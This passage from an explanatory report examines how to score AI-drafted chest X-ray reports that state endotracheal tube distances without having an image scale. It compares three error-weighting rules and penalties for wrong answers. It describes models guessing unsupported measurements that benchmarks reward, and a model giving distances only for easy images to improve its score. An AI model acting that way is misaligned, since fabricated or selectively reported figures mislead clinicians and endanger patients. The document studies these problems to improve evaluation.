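The three most senior radiologists then reviewed every case with a possible critical error and decided by majority. After their review, the share of reports with a critical error fell from 4.7% to 3.1% for the AI drafts and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the original reports. The gap stayed just under 2 percentage points, but critical errors went from being about 1.6 times as common in the AI drafts as in the original reports to about 2.6 times.

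These disagreements cover all kinds of findings, and a distance is easier to check than most. The two intensive care doctors who marked images for Oliver and colleagues differed by 0.60 cm on average, which is modest for a safe range 4 cm wide. Evaluators could therefore set the tolerance and the safe range before the review and apply them to every report. Reviewers would then measure the tube without deciding each time whether the error mattered.

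### Three ways to weight an error

One approach is to count every unsupported number as an error. The best argument for this is that a stated distance implies a measurement, and the reader cannot recognise a guess. Even if a guess of 3.7 cm happens to be correct, it gives no reason to trust the next figure. Lim and colleagues used this rule, counting unsupported sizes and distances as hallucinations. It is also easy to apply because it needs no reference measurement.

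The rule gives trivial and dangerous errors the same weight, and it gives no credit for good estimates based on the anatomy. Evaluators also need to know exactly what input the model received, which the developers of a commercial system may not disclose.

Another position is to **count only errors beyond a tolerance**. Even careful doctors disagree by several millimetres, so small differences may come from the reference measurement rather than the draft. A tolerance allows for this without requiring agreement on the safe range, and it applies the same standard to models with and without a scale. Heiman and colleagues use a limit of 1.5 cm.

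With a tolerance of 1.5 cm, however, a guess is often close enough to pass. The distances from Kara and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 1.70 cm. If they follow a bell curve, a constant guess near the centre falls within 1.5 cm about 62% of the time. A tolerance of 0.5 cm lowers that share to about 23%, but measurements by two careful doctors would then often fail the test as well.

The remaining position is to **count only errors that change a decision**. Patients are harmed when staff fail to move a misplaced tube or move one that was fine, so an evaluation should measure those mistakes directly. The radiologists who judged the MAIRA-2 and Med-Gemini drafts clinically equivalent seem to have reasoned this way, and *MedVision* uses a similar test for its clinical categories.

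This approach depends on the chosen limits. It also gives credit to many guesses, because most tubes are well placed. About 76% of the tubes that Chen and colleagues measured lay 2 to 7 cm above the carina. A model that always wrote 4 cm would lead to the right decision for all of those tubes and none of the others.

The table applies each position to the four cases, assuming the model had no scale. The tolerance is 1.5 cm and the safe range is 3 to 7 cm.

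| Draft | True distance | Every unsupported number | Beyond tolerance | Changes a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 cm | 3.7 cm | **Error** | No error | No error |
| 4.5 cm | 1.5 cm | **Error** | **Error** | **Error** |
| 3.7 cm | 3.7 cm | **Error** | No error | No error |
| "Mid trachea" | 3.7 cm | No error | No error | No error |

The tolerance and the decision rule agree on all four cases, but they can disagree on others. If a draft gives 3.2 cm for a tube at 2.7 cm, the error is only 0.5 cm, but it makes a tube that is too low appear to be in the safe range. If a draft gives 6.8 cm for a tube at 3.2 cm, the error is 3.6 cm, but both distances are within the safe range. The second error could still cause harm later, for example if staff pushed the tube further in because they believed it was close to the upper limit.

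All three positions accept "mid trachea", but not all existing scoring rules do. If an evaluator sets a missing distance to 0 cm, as Heiman and colleagues describe in their methods, a draft that says "mid trachea" for a tube at 3.7 cm has an error of 3.7 cm. Writing 4.5 cm for the same tube gives an error of only 0.8 cm. Even writing 4.5 cm for a tube at 1.5 cm gives a smaller error, 3.0 cm, so a developer who optimised for this rule would train the model to guess a distance.

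### Why scoring without a penalty rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in general terms in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Under the usual grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

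Kalai and colleagues compare language model benchmarks to an exam in which students lose nothing for wrong answers. A student who doesn't know a date does better to write "September 30" than to leave a blank, and "sometime in autumn" may earn nothing even if it is true. Similarly, a model that writes "mid trachea" may score lower than one that writes "3.7 cm". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

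Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The evaluator chooses a confidence threshold t, and each wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

For distances, the evaluator first has to define a correct answer, for example one within 1.5 cm of the reference. Suppose a model's guesses meet that standard 22% of the time, roughly the rate that Heiman and colleagues report for GPT-4o before correction. The expected score is then

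0.22 − 0.78 × 3 = −2.12

compared with 0 for giving no number. The true rate for GPT-4o may be higher, because its failures may include drafts without a distance. The table adds a constant guess and the program from Chen and colleagues, which has the correct scale.

| Source of the distance | Within 1.5 cm | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 0.22 | −0.56 | **−2.12** |
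| Constant guess | 62% | 0.62 | 0.24 | **−0.52** |
| Program by Chen and colleagues | 93% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| No number | Not applicable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, even the worst guesses score higher than giving no number. With a penalty of 1, a constant guess still scores higher. With a penalty of 3, guessing scores lower than giving no number, and the program's score is still clearly positive.

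The penalty for a wrong answer has to suit the definition of a correct one. If the evaluator scores only the decision, using the 2 to 7 cm range, a constant guess is right for 76% of the tubes in the data from Chen and colleagues. Its expected score at t = 0.75 is 0.04, so guessing is still slightly better than abstaining. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, uses a penalty of 4, equivalent to t = 0.8. With that penalty, the constant guess would score about −0.2.

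Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that models can abstain when their confidence is below it. An evaluator could tell a report-generating model to give a distance only if it is more than 75% confident of being within 1.5 cm. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* instead applied the penalty afterwards, without mentioning it in the instructions. This measures how a product behaves as delivered, which matters more to a hospital whose staff can't change the prompt. Stating the rule is fairer when comparing models that can follow it.

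A stated threshold also lets the model give a less precise answer. With only the typical distances to go on, it would need a range of about 2.3 to 6.3 cm to be right 75% of the time, which is too wide to be much use. If it could estimate from anatomy with the 0.64 cm uncertainty calculated earlier, a range of about 3.0 to 4.4 cm would be enough for a tube it estimated to be at 3.7 cm. The range would show the reader how uncertain the distance was, though it would still be an estimate rather than a measurement.

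Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, so an error of 1.6 cm receives the same penalty as one of 10 cm. They also acknowledge that it doesn't cover cases where the correct answer depends on context missing from the prompt. Pixel spacing is an example of such context, since the radiologist had it and the model didn't. A penalty can discourage the model from guessing, but the evaluator still has to check the inputs to know whether a correct answer was a guess.

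### Reporting three figures instead of one

The approaches above measure different things, so combining them into one score loses information. A more useful scheme, which draws on all of them, would report three figures separately:

- **Support:** the share of scale-dependent values that the model stated without having a scale.
- **Size of error:** the mean absolute error and the share of errors beyond a fixed tolerance, alongside the results for a constant guess and for two doctors.
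- **Consequence:** the share of misplaced tubes that the draft describes as well placed, and the share of well-placed tubes that it describes as misplaced.

Evaluators should also report how many tubes the draft mentioned and how many of those it gave a distance for. Otherwise, a model could improve its average error by giving distances only for the easiest images. Applying the penalty from Kalai and colleagues to the stated distances would show whether the model should have given fewer.

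The results from Heiman and colleagues show why the separation helps. RaDialog's drafts and the corrected MAIRA-2 drafts have the same average error, 0.99 cm. But the corrected drafts, which use distances measured with a known scale, identify 77% of the misplaced tubes, compared with 29% for RaDialog's. The comparison isn't exact, because the models found different tubes, but a reader who saw only the average error would think the two sets of drafts were equally good.

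If a report gives 4.5 cm when the true distance is 3.7 cm, the scheme would record the figure as unsupported, 0.8 cm off and harmless. If the tube is actually at 1.5 cm, the same figure would be unsupported, 3.0 cm off and dangerous. A guess of 3.7 cm that happened to be correct would count only as unsupported, and "mid trachea", if true, would not count under any heading. Because the scheme records support, size of error and harm separately, evaluators would not have to decide how many lucky guesses are as bad as one missed tube.

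Someone still has to weight the errors when choosing a model, because three separate figures don't produce a ranking and a developer can advertise whichever one looks best. Training a model on the results also requires weights, to combine the figures into a single reward. A hospital could set them for its own patients, as the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* proposes for its framework, and publish the separate figures so that others can apply different weights.

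The scheme also takes more work than comparing texts automatically. Developers have to record and disclose what each model received, including any resizing. Radiologists have to mark the tip and the carina on images with a known scale, ideally with two people marking each image.

The consequence figure requires the most data. In the Mayo Clinic data, 8.4% of all devices were misplaced. If tubes were misplaced at the same rate, a test set with 182 tubes would contain only about 15 misplaced ones. If a model recognised half of them, the margin of error on that proportion would be about 25 percentage points either way. Adding more misplaced tubes to the test set would narrow the margin, but the overall averages would no longer reflect ordinary patients. Evaluators would then have to report results for misplaced and well-placed tubes separately, or reweight them to match the hospital's usual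 mix.
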